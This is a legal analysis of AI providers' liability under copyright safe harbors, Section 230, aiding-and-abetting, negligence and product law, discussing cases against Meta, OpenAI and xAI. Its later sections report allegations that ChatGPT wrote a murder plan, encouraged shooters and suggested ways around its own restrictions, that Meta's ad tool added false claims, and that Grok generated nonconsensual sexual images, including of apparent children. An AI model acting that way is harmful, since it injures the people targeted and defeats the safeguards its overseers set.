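AI companies are most likely to rely on the category for storage, which has many conditions. The host must register an agent to receive complaints. It must quickly remove particular material if it learns that the material infringes, learns of facts that make this apparent, or receives a proper notice from a copyright owner. It must also not receive a financial benefit directly attributable to infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. This condition resembles vicarious liability, but courts have required more control than the ability to delete files, since every host that obeys takedown notices has that ability.

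Two further conditions apply to all four categories. The company must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It must also accommodate standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify their works, if the industry has agreed on any.

A notice must name the copyrighted work, identify the infringing material, and give the host enough information to find it. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and swear that they have authority to act for the owner. A notice that leaves out the essentials does not count as evidence that the host knew of the infringement. If the person who posted the material sends a counter-notice, the host must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues that person first. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes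 can owe damages for the resulting harm.

Under the statute, a host can keep its protection without monitoring its service or looking for infringement, but if it looks and finds an infringing copy, it has to remove it. An image service that used software to recognize famous characters in stored pictures would find such copies regularly. It could easily delete each one and remain protected, but a competitor without the software would have no such discoveries to act on.

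### Is a generated picture stored for a user?

Suppose the subscriber who asked for a plumber finds the picture in an online folder that the service keeps for each account. The service can argue that it stores the picture at the subscriber's direction. This argument follows naturally from *Cartoon Network*, because if the user made the copy by pressing the button, the user presumably also decided that the service should keep it.

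The statute protects a host only against liability for infringement "by reason of the storage", but the character's owner mainly objects to the making of the picture, which happened before anyone stored it. A provider could therefore be protected from liability for storing the picture and still owe damages for generating it.

Providers can point out that courts have read the copyright safe harbor for storage "at the direction of a user" generously. In *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners* (2013), the Ninth Circuit protected a video site whose software automatically converted users' uploads into a playable format. The conversion made new copies, but the court treated it as part of giving access to what users had stored. An image service might argue that generation is also an automatic step in producing a stored file. The comparison is weak, because the video site only reformatted films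 that users had uploaded, while the image service uses a written prompt to create an image that the user never supplied.

The provider has a better argument if the subscriber uploads a picture of the character and asks for a version in watercolour. The service stores the upload at the user's direction, and the protected expression in the result comes from that upload. These facts are close to those in *Quizlet*, where Judge Hsu applied the harbor to a site whose AI tools worked on students' uploads. Thompson Coburn notes that the judge applied it only as an alternative ground, after rejecting the claim of direct infringement, so even here a provider has limited support.

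### What a notice can take down

Notice and takedown works fairly well for a public gallery. Each picture has an address, the copyright owner can find it with a search, and the service can delete it. Midjourney's complaint that the studios never used its takedown procedure is strongest for its Explore page. It is less clear whether the gallery qualifies for the safe harbor. If subscribers choose to publish their pictures, the service is storing and showing them much as a video site does. If the service publishes everything by default, or employees pick the best pictures for the front page, it is harder to describe the display as the user's decision.

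A copyright owner can rarely report a privately generated picture, because nobody outside the account can see it. The owner may discover it months later on a shirt, but a notice to the image service would then remove only the original file. The service may also have made thousands of similar pictures for other subscribers, and the owner can identify them only by obtaining its records in a lawsuit, which the takedown system is meant to avoid.

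Removing one picture also leaves the model that generated it unchanged. The owner cannot ask the provider to delete the plumber from the model, because the model uses the same weights to draw other figures. The provider could retrain the model, block certain prompts, or withdraw the model altogether, but Section 512's safe harbor does not require any of these steps. It requires a host to remove located material, not to prevent the next copy, so a service could delete the reported plumber and generate another the same day.

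The system suits open-weight models better when a website hosts a model that a user uploaded. Suppose the hobbyist who fine-tuned a plumber generator uploads it to a site where people share models. The site is storing a user's file at a known address, which the harbor covers. It doesn't have to decide whether the weights themselves infringe, which is open to argument. It can remove the file, wait for a counter-notice, and leave the owner and the hobbyist to settle the dispute in court. Copies that people have already downloaded will stay in circulation. The harbor doesn't protect a developer that publishes its own model, because the developer put the file there itself.

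These rules give a provider a small reason to keep its users' pictures private. A public gallery attracts notices, and the provider must respond to each one and learns of a specific infringement from it. A provider with no gallery receives few notices and rarely has to apply its policy on repeat infringers. Keeping pictures private may also suit copyright owners, because fewer people see the copies, but it makes infringement harder to find.

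### Post University v. Learneo

The March 2026 verdict against Course Hero, the study site that Learneo owns, shows that removing material on request may not be enough. Post University, a for-profit institution in Connecticut, told Course Hero about pages that it believed contained its teaching materials and warned that there were probably more. Course Hero eventually disabled the content on those pages but, according to Crowell & Moring's *Is Course Hero Heading to Summer School After Summary Judgment Loss?*, did not address the university's complaint that the way the site worked made policing difficult.

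The jury found that Course Hero had infringed five registered works and rejected its safe harbor defence for all five. Thompson Coburn thinks this was probably because Course Hero had rebranded the documents and sold access to them, so it was no longer merely storing them. That is plausible, but the verdict form gives no reasons. The jury may instead have decided that Course Hero removed the pages too slowly, or that it profited directly from infringement it could control.

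The section 512 safe harbor could have saved Course Hero only the $114.85 awarded for infringement, because it does not cover claims over ownership notices. The jury counted 1,458 instances of false copyright information and 1,557 of removed or altered information, and awarded the maximum of $25,000 for each. Such claims do not require a registered copyright. An owner with thousands of unregistered documents can therefore threaten a company with a very large award even if the company handles every takedown notice correctly.

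An AI company that rewrites users' documents runs a similar risk. If a summarizing tool drops the author's name from an uploaded textbook chapter and adds the company's logo, the copyright owner may try to bring the same claims. The statute would require the owner to prove certain kinds of knowledge or intent as well as the missing name. In May 2026 Course Hero's owner asked for a new trial or a smaller award (Weld 2026, *Course Hero Operator Wants 'Whopping' $75M IP Verdict Cut*). The university filed motions of its own (BYU Copyright Blog, *Movement in Post Case*). No ruling on them had been reported by early December.

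### What the copyright harbor is worth after Cox

Justice Sotomayor warned that *Cox* would leave internet providers with no reason to meet the safe harbor's conditions. Her prediction is most plausible for companies that only carry data, because contributory liability was their main legal risk. Hosts also copy and display what users upload, which can support a claim of direct infringement if a court finds volitional conduct. They can still face claims of vicarious liability too. Section 512 can still protect them against both kinds of claim, so they have good reason to keep their takedown systems running.

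The notice-and-takedown safe harbor does much less for a company that generates pictures. If a court decides that the user made the picture, *Cox* already protects a provider that neither encouraged infringement nor tailored its service to it. If the court decides that the provider made the picture, the provider needs a safe harbor, but the one for storage probably does not cover generating pictures. A provider could also face vicarious liability for a picture the user made. It might then invoke the safe harbor for stored pictures, but a copyright owner who proves control and direct profit will have shown most of what is needed to disqualify the provider.

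The harbor therefore gives an image service a reason to answer notices about its gallery and to close the accounts of people who repeatedly post copies there, but hardly any reason to stop the model from drawing the plumber.

### Section 230

Section 230 does not apply to the copyright claims discussed so far, because it does not affect intellectual property law. It matters for claims of fraud, defamation or other wrongs under state law. Suppose the subscriber's shirts showed a living actor instead of a plumber. The actor could sue under state laws that protect a person's name and face. In the Ninth Circuit, section 230 can block that claim, because the court reads the exception for intellectual property as covering only federal rights. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that courts elsewhere have often disagreed.

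Section 230's central rule bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of material that came from someone else, whom the statute calls an "information content provider" (U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*). *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* (Ryan, 2024) divides this rule into three requirements. First, the defendant must run an interactive computer service, which courts define broadly enough to include websites, search engines and probably many AI services. Second, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, for example by faulting it for not removing a post. Third, the information must come from someone else.

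Unlike section 512, Section 230 has no notice procedure. In a 2025 case that Goldman's blog describes, a California court protected a website that refused to delete a user's accusations even though the user had agreed to their removal. Another provision of Section 230 protects companies that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. Congress wanted websites to moderate without fearing that moderation would make them liable for whatever they missed.

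A company loses Section 230's protection for content it helped to create. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the same content can have more than one provider. Read literally, "in part" could cover a site that only corrected a comma, so courts ask whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful.

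The leading example is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A website that matched people looking for shared housing required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and let them search by the answers. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230 did not protect the site for those questions, because the site had helped to produce the alleged discrimination. Section 230 did protect the site for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked. The court described protected features as "neutral tools" but never defined the phrase, and judges have struggled with it since.

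A company can also contribute by working with the people who supply the content. In *U.S. v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the Second Circuit considered a kind of app store for car software, including programs that defeat emission controls. The government alleged that the company had recruited the makers of those programs and tested its system with them before launch. The court found these allegations enough to overcome section 230 at that stage of the case. Goldman objects that every app store works with developers to make their apps compatible. A site for sharing AI models would face the same risk if it courted people who build models for fraud.

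### Scam advertisements and Meta's AI tools

The closest rulings on generative AI concern fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, learned in 2019 that scammers were using his name and face to promote cryptocurrency. He complained repeatedly to Meta, which owns both platforms, and then sued it. A California state court dismissed the case in 2022, mainly under Section 230, but it moved to federal court after he amended his complaint.

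In June 2024, in *Forrest v. Meta*, Judge Casey Pitts let much of Forrest's suit over scam advertisements proceed. Forrest alleged that Meta's software took basic material from the scammers, mixed and matched images and text, and used generative AI to produce versions that people were more likely to click. Pitts held that this raised a factual dispute about whether the tools were neutral or contributed to what made the advertisements illegal. Because Section 230 is a defence, Meta had to show that no such dispute existed.

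*Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the ruling because Forrest never clearly alleged what the tools had added. If vague allegations are enough to get past section 230, a lawsuit can cost a company a lot of money before anyone learns whether the allegations are true. The criticism is fair, though Forrest can't easily say what happened inside Meta's software.

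In August 2026 the court found that Meta had failed to preserve data about how its tools altered the advertisements, and called this gross negligence. Where complete delivery records are missing, the court will presume that Meta used every alteration its software created for an advertisement. Forrest will also recover legal fees. Any company that plans to argue that its AI added nothing important now has a strong reason to keep records of the AI's changes.

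The second case, *Bouck v. Meta*, involved a pump-and-dump fraud. Advertisements led people to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a small Chinese company, China Liberal Education. The scammers had placed at least 86 variations of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known analyst at Bank of America. The shares ended up nearly worthless.

The investors alleged that the scammers had used three Meta tools. One chose the layout and placement of each advertisement, another recombined the advertiser's pictures and text, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, generated new text and images. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the March 2026 ruling by Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, who refused to dismiss the case under section 230. He relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked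 Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool repeated the phrase and added new ones, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would never have written this without a scammer's prompt, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

How much the tool contributed to the fraud in that example is debatable. The prompt already contained the impossible return, and a human copywriter who improved the wording would not have invented that lie. But the tool added a new false statement, "proven system", which may well have made the advertisement more convincing. At this stage the investors had to show only that a material contribution was plausible.

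Seeborg also let them argue that Meta knew about the fraud. He thought the advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer knowledge from the fact that they had passed Meta's review. Meta answered that the review was largely automated, but he replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim ignorance. He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud even earlier, when a scammer asked the AI tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

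This part of the ruling is the most troubling for AI companies because software reads every prompt that a hosted model receives. If reading by software amounts to knowing, the company knows everything its users ask for, and its position is worse if a filter examined a request and let it through. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, faults Seeborg for dealing so briefly with the question of when a machine knows something. Seeborg's reasoning is easier to defend for obviously suspicious advertisements than for ordinary requests whose harmful purpose the user conceals.

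### How Bouck ended

Seeborg still dismissed the case on June 11, 2026, under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars many class actions that use state law to complain of false statements about securities. The investors had argued that Meta helped create the lies, because they needed to avoid section 230. But that argument turned the case into a complaint about Meta's own false statements in connection with the purchase of shares, which the 1998 act does not allow them to bring under state law. Seeborg added that the claims would have failed on the merits if the statements had not mattered to the investors' purchases.

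In July the same court dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. That reason applies only to securities cases, so it should not affect someone who lost money on a fake medicine, or Forrest, whose complaint is about his name and face rather than shares he bought. The March ruling on section 230 therefore remains useful to other plaintiffs, although it does not bind other judges and the case ended before anyone had to prove what Meta's tools wrote.

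Seeborg decided a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day in March and reached the opposite result on section 230. John Suddeth, a Florida investment professional, and others sued because scammers had impersonated them to promote another Chinese stock, which lost about 90% of its value in minutes. They alleged that the scammers had uploaded the finished advertisements and that Meta's algorithms had spread them. Seeborg's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that section 230 protects spreading someone else's lie, because Meta's targeting tools were neutral and the scammers alone had chosen to misuse them.

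The two frauds were nearly identical, so the cases differed mainly in what the plaintiffs said Meta's software had done. That gives later plaintiffs a reason to allege that AI helped write the advertisement. In October 2026 Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging that it both profited from scam advertisements and helped create them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). Suddeth's group also filed again, and by August Meta was once more relying on section 230 (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026).

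Courts do not all agree that distribution is protected from liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous "blackout challenge" to a child. But in December 2024, a California federal court held that X did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) advises companies to keep hosting separate from generating and to label what the AI produced. Doing so would help a court distinguish hosting from generating, but it would also give platforms a reason not to offer AI writing tools at all, including harmless ones.

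### Is a chatbot's answer someone else's content?

Section 230 is harder to invoke for a chatbot, which often writes the whole answer, than for Meta's tools, which embellished advertisements that someone else had ordered. In Nolan (2025), *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma distinguishes AI that extracts quotations and snippets from AI that generates new text. She expects courts to protect extraction as they protect search engines, but says generated text looks far more like "authored speech". Ryan argues similarly, from section 230's words "in whole or in part", that a company whose model composes a sentence is at least partly responsible for creating it.

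The argument for protection begins with the premise that a model writes only when a user prompts it and learned to write from other people's texts. Some courts have protected algorithms that treat all content alike, and a company could argue that its model processes every prompt in the same neutral way. The statute offers some support, since its definition of an interactive computer service includes any "access software provider" that enables multiple users to access a server. That term covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganize and translate it, which arguably includes a model that summarizes a web page.

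That definition determines who can claim the protection, but not whose information is at issue. A company can be both a protected service and the creator of a particular statement. The definition also includes nothing about writing or inventing. When someone runs an open-weight model on a laptop, the developer may not even meet the definition, since it may not be giving anyone access to a server.

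The material-contribution test suggests that Section 230 protection should depend on where the unlawful part came from. If a chatbot accurately summarizes a newspaper article that falsely accuses a dentist of stealing from patients, the accusation is the newspaper's, and the chatbot's company has a reasonable claim to protection. If a user asks about the dentist and the chatbot invents the theft, nobody else supplied the accusation, and the company's claim is very weak. If the user tells the chatbot to write a convincing story about the theft, the user supplied the accusation and the model supplied the details that make it believable. *Bouck* points toward treating both the user and the company as creators in that last case.

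A provider may argue under both copyright law and section 230 that the output is the user's, but a court could accept that argument under one and reject it under the other. Under copyright's volitional conduct rule, judges tend to look for the one party that made the copy. Section 230 expressly allows for several creators, so a defendant that created part of the unlawful content loses its protection even if the user created the rest.

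Character.AI, a chatbot company, did not raise section 230 when the family of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide sued it. Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on the case against the company, takes this as a sign that such companies doubt the defence would succeed. This is weak evidence, since defendants leave out arguments for many reasons and Furlong was on the other side. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still described it as unsettled whether section 230 protects AI features that summarize or transform content.

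A provider that loses section 230 protection because a generated answer is not the user's words does not necessarily gain the stronger protection that the First Amendment gives a company's own speech. Crowell & Moring's follow-up, *The Pipe, Not the Posts: Part Deux* (2026), warns that a generated answer might receive neither protection. It bases this warning on an August 2026 ruling that social media feeds are not the platforms' own expression. The platforms have appealed, and the ruling has little direct bearing on text that a model composes, because feeds select what users wrote.

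### Proposals to change the statutes

Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have removed section 230 protection for generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the Senate did not pass it. According to Nolan, Hawley has continued to argue for repealing section 230 altogether.

An exclusion of this kind would mean that courts no longer had to decide whose content an AI's answer is. It would not make the provider liable, because a plaintiff would still have to prove fraud, defamation or some other wrong, as the investors in *Bouck* had to. A broadly drafted exclusion might also cover a website that uses AI to translate a user's post faithfully, exposing the site to liability for what the user wrote. Courts can already use the material-contribution test to distinguish a faithful translation from an accusation the AI invented, but only after expensive litigation.

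The other possible reform is a safe harbor for AI companies that act on notices. Congress last amended section 512 in 2010, long before generative image services existed, and its procedures would need to be redesigned for them. A notice would have to describe what the model should stop producing, because it could not point to a file. The Ninth Circuit's order in *Napster*, which made record companies identify their works first, is a rough precedent. An owner might submit a character's name and some reference pictures, and the service would keep its protection by blocking close matches in future.

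Requiring an AI service to block pictures of material that owners have listed would be a heavier duty than requiring it to delete a file, because the service would have to check every new picture against the list. It would also block some lawful pictures. The present counter-notice procedure lets a person defend a particular upload, but it does not help a cartoonist whose parody the service will not generate. A workable version would need a way for users to challenge a block, and penalties for owners who list material they do not own.

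Such a harbor might attract few providers. A company accepts conditions in exchange for protection only if it would otherwise be at risk, and *Cox* has removed much of the risk of contributory liability. The harbor would become attractive if courts began to hold that providers make the copies themselves, or if Congress restored liability for knowing assistance.

Outside copyright, AI providers may already have more reason to accept a duty to act on notices in exchange for legal protection, since Section 230 probably does not cover much of what their models write. The European Union's Digital Services Act already ties a host's protection to how it responds to notices about all kinds of illegal content. An American rule for chatbots could similarly protect a company that stopped repeating a false accusation after the victim reported it. A dentist who was falsely accused could identify the falsehood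 far more easily than a copyright owner can find an infringing picture made in private. But the company would have to suppress every wording of the accusation without suppressing true statements about the dentist. The easiest way to comply would be to block the dentist's name entirely.

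## When users injure others: aiding and abetting, negligence and product liability

If a user shoots someone, defrauds them or depicts them naked, the victim has two main ways to hold the AI provider liable in tort. The victim can argue that the provider helped the user do wrong, a form of secondary liability called aiding and abetting, or that the provider was itself negligent or supplied a defectively designed product. Negligence and design claims do not require proof that the provider wanted anyone to get hurt, so they suit plaintiffs who have no incriminating advertisement or message to show a jury.

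### Knowing and substantial assistance

American courts take much of their law on civil aiding and abetting from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). A burglar in Washington killed a homeowner who surprised him during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, knew nothing of the killing, but for years she had kept the books and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods. The appeals court held her liable for the death because violence was a foreseeable result of the burglaries.

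Under the court's test, the person helped must commit a wrong that causes an injury, the helper must be generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and the helper must knowingly give substantial help. To decide whether help is substantial, courts consider the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, and the helper's state of mind.

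In 2016, Congress let victims of international terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an attack, and it pointed to *Halberstam* as the proper framework (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*). The Supreme Court applied that statute in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the family of a victim of an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. The family argued that the companies had permitted ISIS to recruit, raise money and spread its views on their platforms (Mayer Brown, 2023).

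The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. The companies had let ISIS use services open to anyone, and their algorithms recommended its videos the same way they recommended cooking videos. The companies knew that ISIS was among their users, but such general knowledge was not enough, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes in *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*.

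According to Faegre Drinker (2023), the help need not be closely tied to the particular attack, but the defendant must have consciously and culpably taken part in it. The slighter or more remote the help, the stronger the evidence must be that the defendant meant to help for it to be held liable. Thomas left open the possibility of liability when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group would itself be participation.

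*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) applied similar reasoning to products. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* reports that Mexico sued seven gun manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided those unlawful sales. Mexico did not identify particular sales that the manufacturers had assisted. The manufacturers sold to law-abiding and dishonest dealers on the same terms, and the Court considered their failure to police the dishonest ones indifference rather than participation.

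Mexico also alleged negligence, public nuisance and defective products (Celis, 2025). But a federal statute bars most suits against gun makers, so its case depended on the aiding and abetting claim. Mexico relied on an exception for companies that "knowingly violated" a law on selling or marketing firearms (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025). AI companies have no such immunity. The ruling makes it harder to treat them as accomplices, but it does not protect them from negligence claims.

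### Is a chatbot a bystander or a helper?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he intends to hurt his neighbour and asks for a plan, and the chatbot writes one. The provider can argue that it is in Twitter's position, since it offers the same service to everyone and no employee saw the request. But Twitter did not write anything for ISIS, whereas the chatbot wrote a plan for one man, in response to the purpose he stated, and gave him something he did not have.

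*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an older case about a book, is a closer match. A contract killer murdered three people by following a manual called *Hit Man*, and the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not prevent the victims' families from suing the publisher for aiding and abetting. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals and knew that some would use the book. AI companies are unlikely to concede that, so the case mainly helps a victim argue that instructions can count as assistance.

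Knowledge is harder to prove. A provider will usually lack knowledge of a particular plan until an employee reads the conversation, unless other judges follow *Bouck* and let a jury infer a company's knowledge from what its software reviewed.

An employee who reads it may then close the account. The provider then knows about the plan but has stopped helping, and saying nothing to the police afterwards is an omission. Under *Taamneh*, omissions count as aiding and abetting only in narrow circumstances, typically where the defendant had a separate duty to act. The victim's case for aiding and abetting is therefore much stronger if staff flagged the man's plan and the service kept answering him.

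The content of the answers matters too. A model that tells a user who plans to injure someone when a hardware shop closes has added very little, even if he has said why he wants to know. Fraud victims face a further difficulty, because a swindler can ask for a polite letter about an overdue invoice without revealing that the invoice is false. Negligence claims are also less useful to them, since courts seldom make a careless company compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

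### Negligence and the intervening crime

A negligence claim concerns the provider's own conduct. The victim must prove that the provider owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury through that failure. A provider can be negligent even if it didn't want anyone to misuse its product.

Duty is often the main obstacle to a negligence claim. American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. But in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a youth who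 had threatened to kill an unnamed local child. Both limits help a chatbot company, because it is not a therapist and a user who fantasizes about violence may not name a victim.

Courts more readily hold a defendant liable for harm done by others if the defendant created or increased the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station argued that the teenagers were responsible, but the court held the station liable because reckless driving was the risk that made the contest dangerous.

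*Weirum* also illustrates how courts treat intervening crimes. A deliberate crime usually breaks the causal chain between a careless defendant and the injury, unless the crime was the hazard that reasonable care should have prevented. A victim would argue that a chatbot's safeguards exist to prevent violence. The provider would answer that millions of people write crime fiction or vent their anger, and that almost none of them hurt anybody. A provider could therefore foresee that some user will hurt someone without foreseeing that a particular user will.

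### Defective design

A product claim concerns the system's design. Courts typically consider whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits given the available alternatives. Both buyers and injured bystanders can sue, and a manufacturer must allow for foreseeable misuse.

The victim of a chatbot user might argue that the company should have trained the model to end conversations about killing people, or should have made it harder for a banned user to return. A victim who argues this way avoids a dispute over what the company knew about one user. Section 230 is also easier to overcome, because the claim concerns the company's own design rather than its failure to remove what somebody posted.

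Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods and not to ideas, so it is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a product. In the suicide case against Character.AI, a Florida federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the company's app was a product for the mother's claims about its design, as opposed to the ideas its characters expressed. Design and ideas are difficult to separate when the alleged defect is that a model writes certain sentences.

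Causation may be even harder to prove. A company can argue that a safer design would have changed nothing because a determined attacker would have found the same facts with a search engine. This is a good answer to a claim about ordinary information, but it is less convincing if the victim alleges that months of sympathetic conversation turned the attacker's fantasy into a decision to act. A claim against the developer of an open-weight model would have to rest on the model's training and the decision to release it.

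### The shootings at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State

By September 2026 OpenAI faced more than fifty suits over deaths and other harms to consumers (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Most concern a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, eighteen, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and then herself. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims over the shooting.

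OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence for not telling the police about her conversations (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Survivors allege that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that managers overruled staff who wanted to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

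If that allegation is true, it defeats the argument that no person knew, but it does not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police. The plaintiffs sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The company has filed a motion arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's policing, schools, gun regulation and mental-health care. The motion does not address who was at fault.

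In December 2026 the judge refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT records secret and ordered their release with most redactions removed. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge considered ChatGPT's exchanges with a self-described minor in mental distress a central issue. If the records show only that she confided in the chatbot, the plaintiffs have a *Tarasoff* claim against a defendant that is not a therapist. If they show that ChatGPT encouraged her, or suggested ways around its own restrictions after the ban, as Mother Jones reported it allegedly did, the case looks more like *Weirum*.

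Victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University have brought similar claims. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The lack of a duty to warn would answer a claim that OpenAI stayed silent, but not that its product gave the gunman useful help. The widow of a man who died in the attack disputes that the First Amendment protects the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In August 2026 a survivor filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

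A North Carolina case comes closest to the man with the neighbour. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the chats confirm this, OpenAI will struggle to describe the help as generic. By early December, no court had published a ruling on whether OpenAI is liable in any of these cases.

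### Sexual images made with Grok

Users of Elon Musk's social network X can summon Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, by replying to a post. After Grok gained an image-editing feature, large numbers of people used it to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed. According to Klasfeld (2026), *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, one study estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

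In a complaint filed in November 2026, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, says that X users asked Grok for explicit versions of a photo she had posted, and that Grok posted them in reply, including pictures without her hijab. X allegedly hid the images from her while everyone else could still see them (Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). If this is true, xAI and X's own system made and published the images, so the claim may not need secondary liability.

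Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X later that month (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The states focus on Grok's design, alleging that it had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). Nudity is not unlawful in itself, so the states will have to connect that mode to pictures of real people who did not consent. A proposed class action from August goes further and alleges that xAI trained Grok on its own abusive outputs (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

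xAI's answer is that users are responsible. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first suit against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The user's guilt would not clear the company, because tort law can hold both liable for the same injury. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) recalls that Musk himself promoted the trend for such pictures, which plaintiffs could present as encouragement.

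So far the rulings are procedural. A California judge let a group of women suing over Grok images remain anonymous (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). xAI then failed to get a proposed class action by women paused or moved to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

The plaintiffs can show foreseeability more easily than the shooting victims can. The purpose of a request to undress a woman in a photograph is clear from the request itself, and the harm follows almost automatically once the picture is public. After the first few days, xAI did not have to predict the misuse, because Grok's replies were public.

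### Laws that name the responsible party

Legislators can avoid many of these disputes by stating who must do what.

The **Take It Down Act**, a 2025 federal law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that mainly host users' material to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, and that the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the duty. The duty fits X well, but it does not stop an image generator from making another picture, and the requirement to remove identical copies does not cover a slightly different one.

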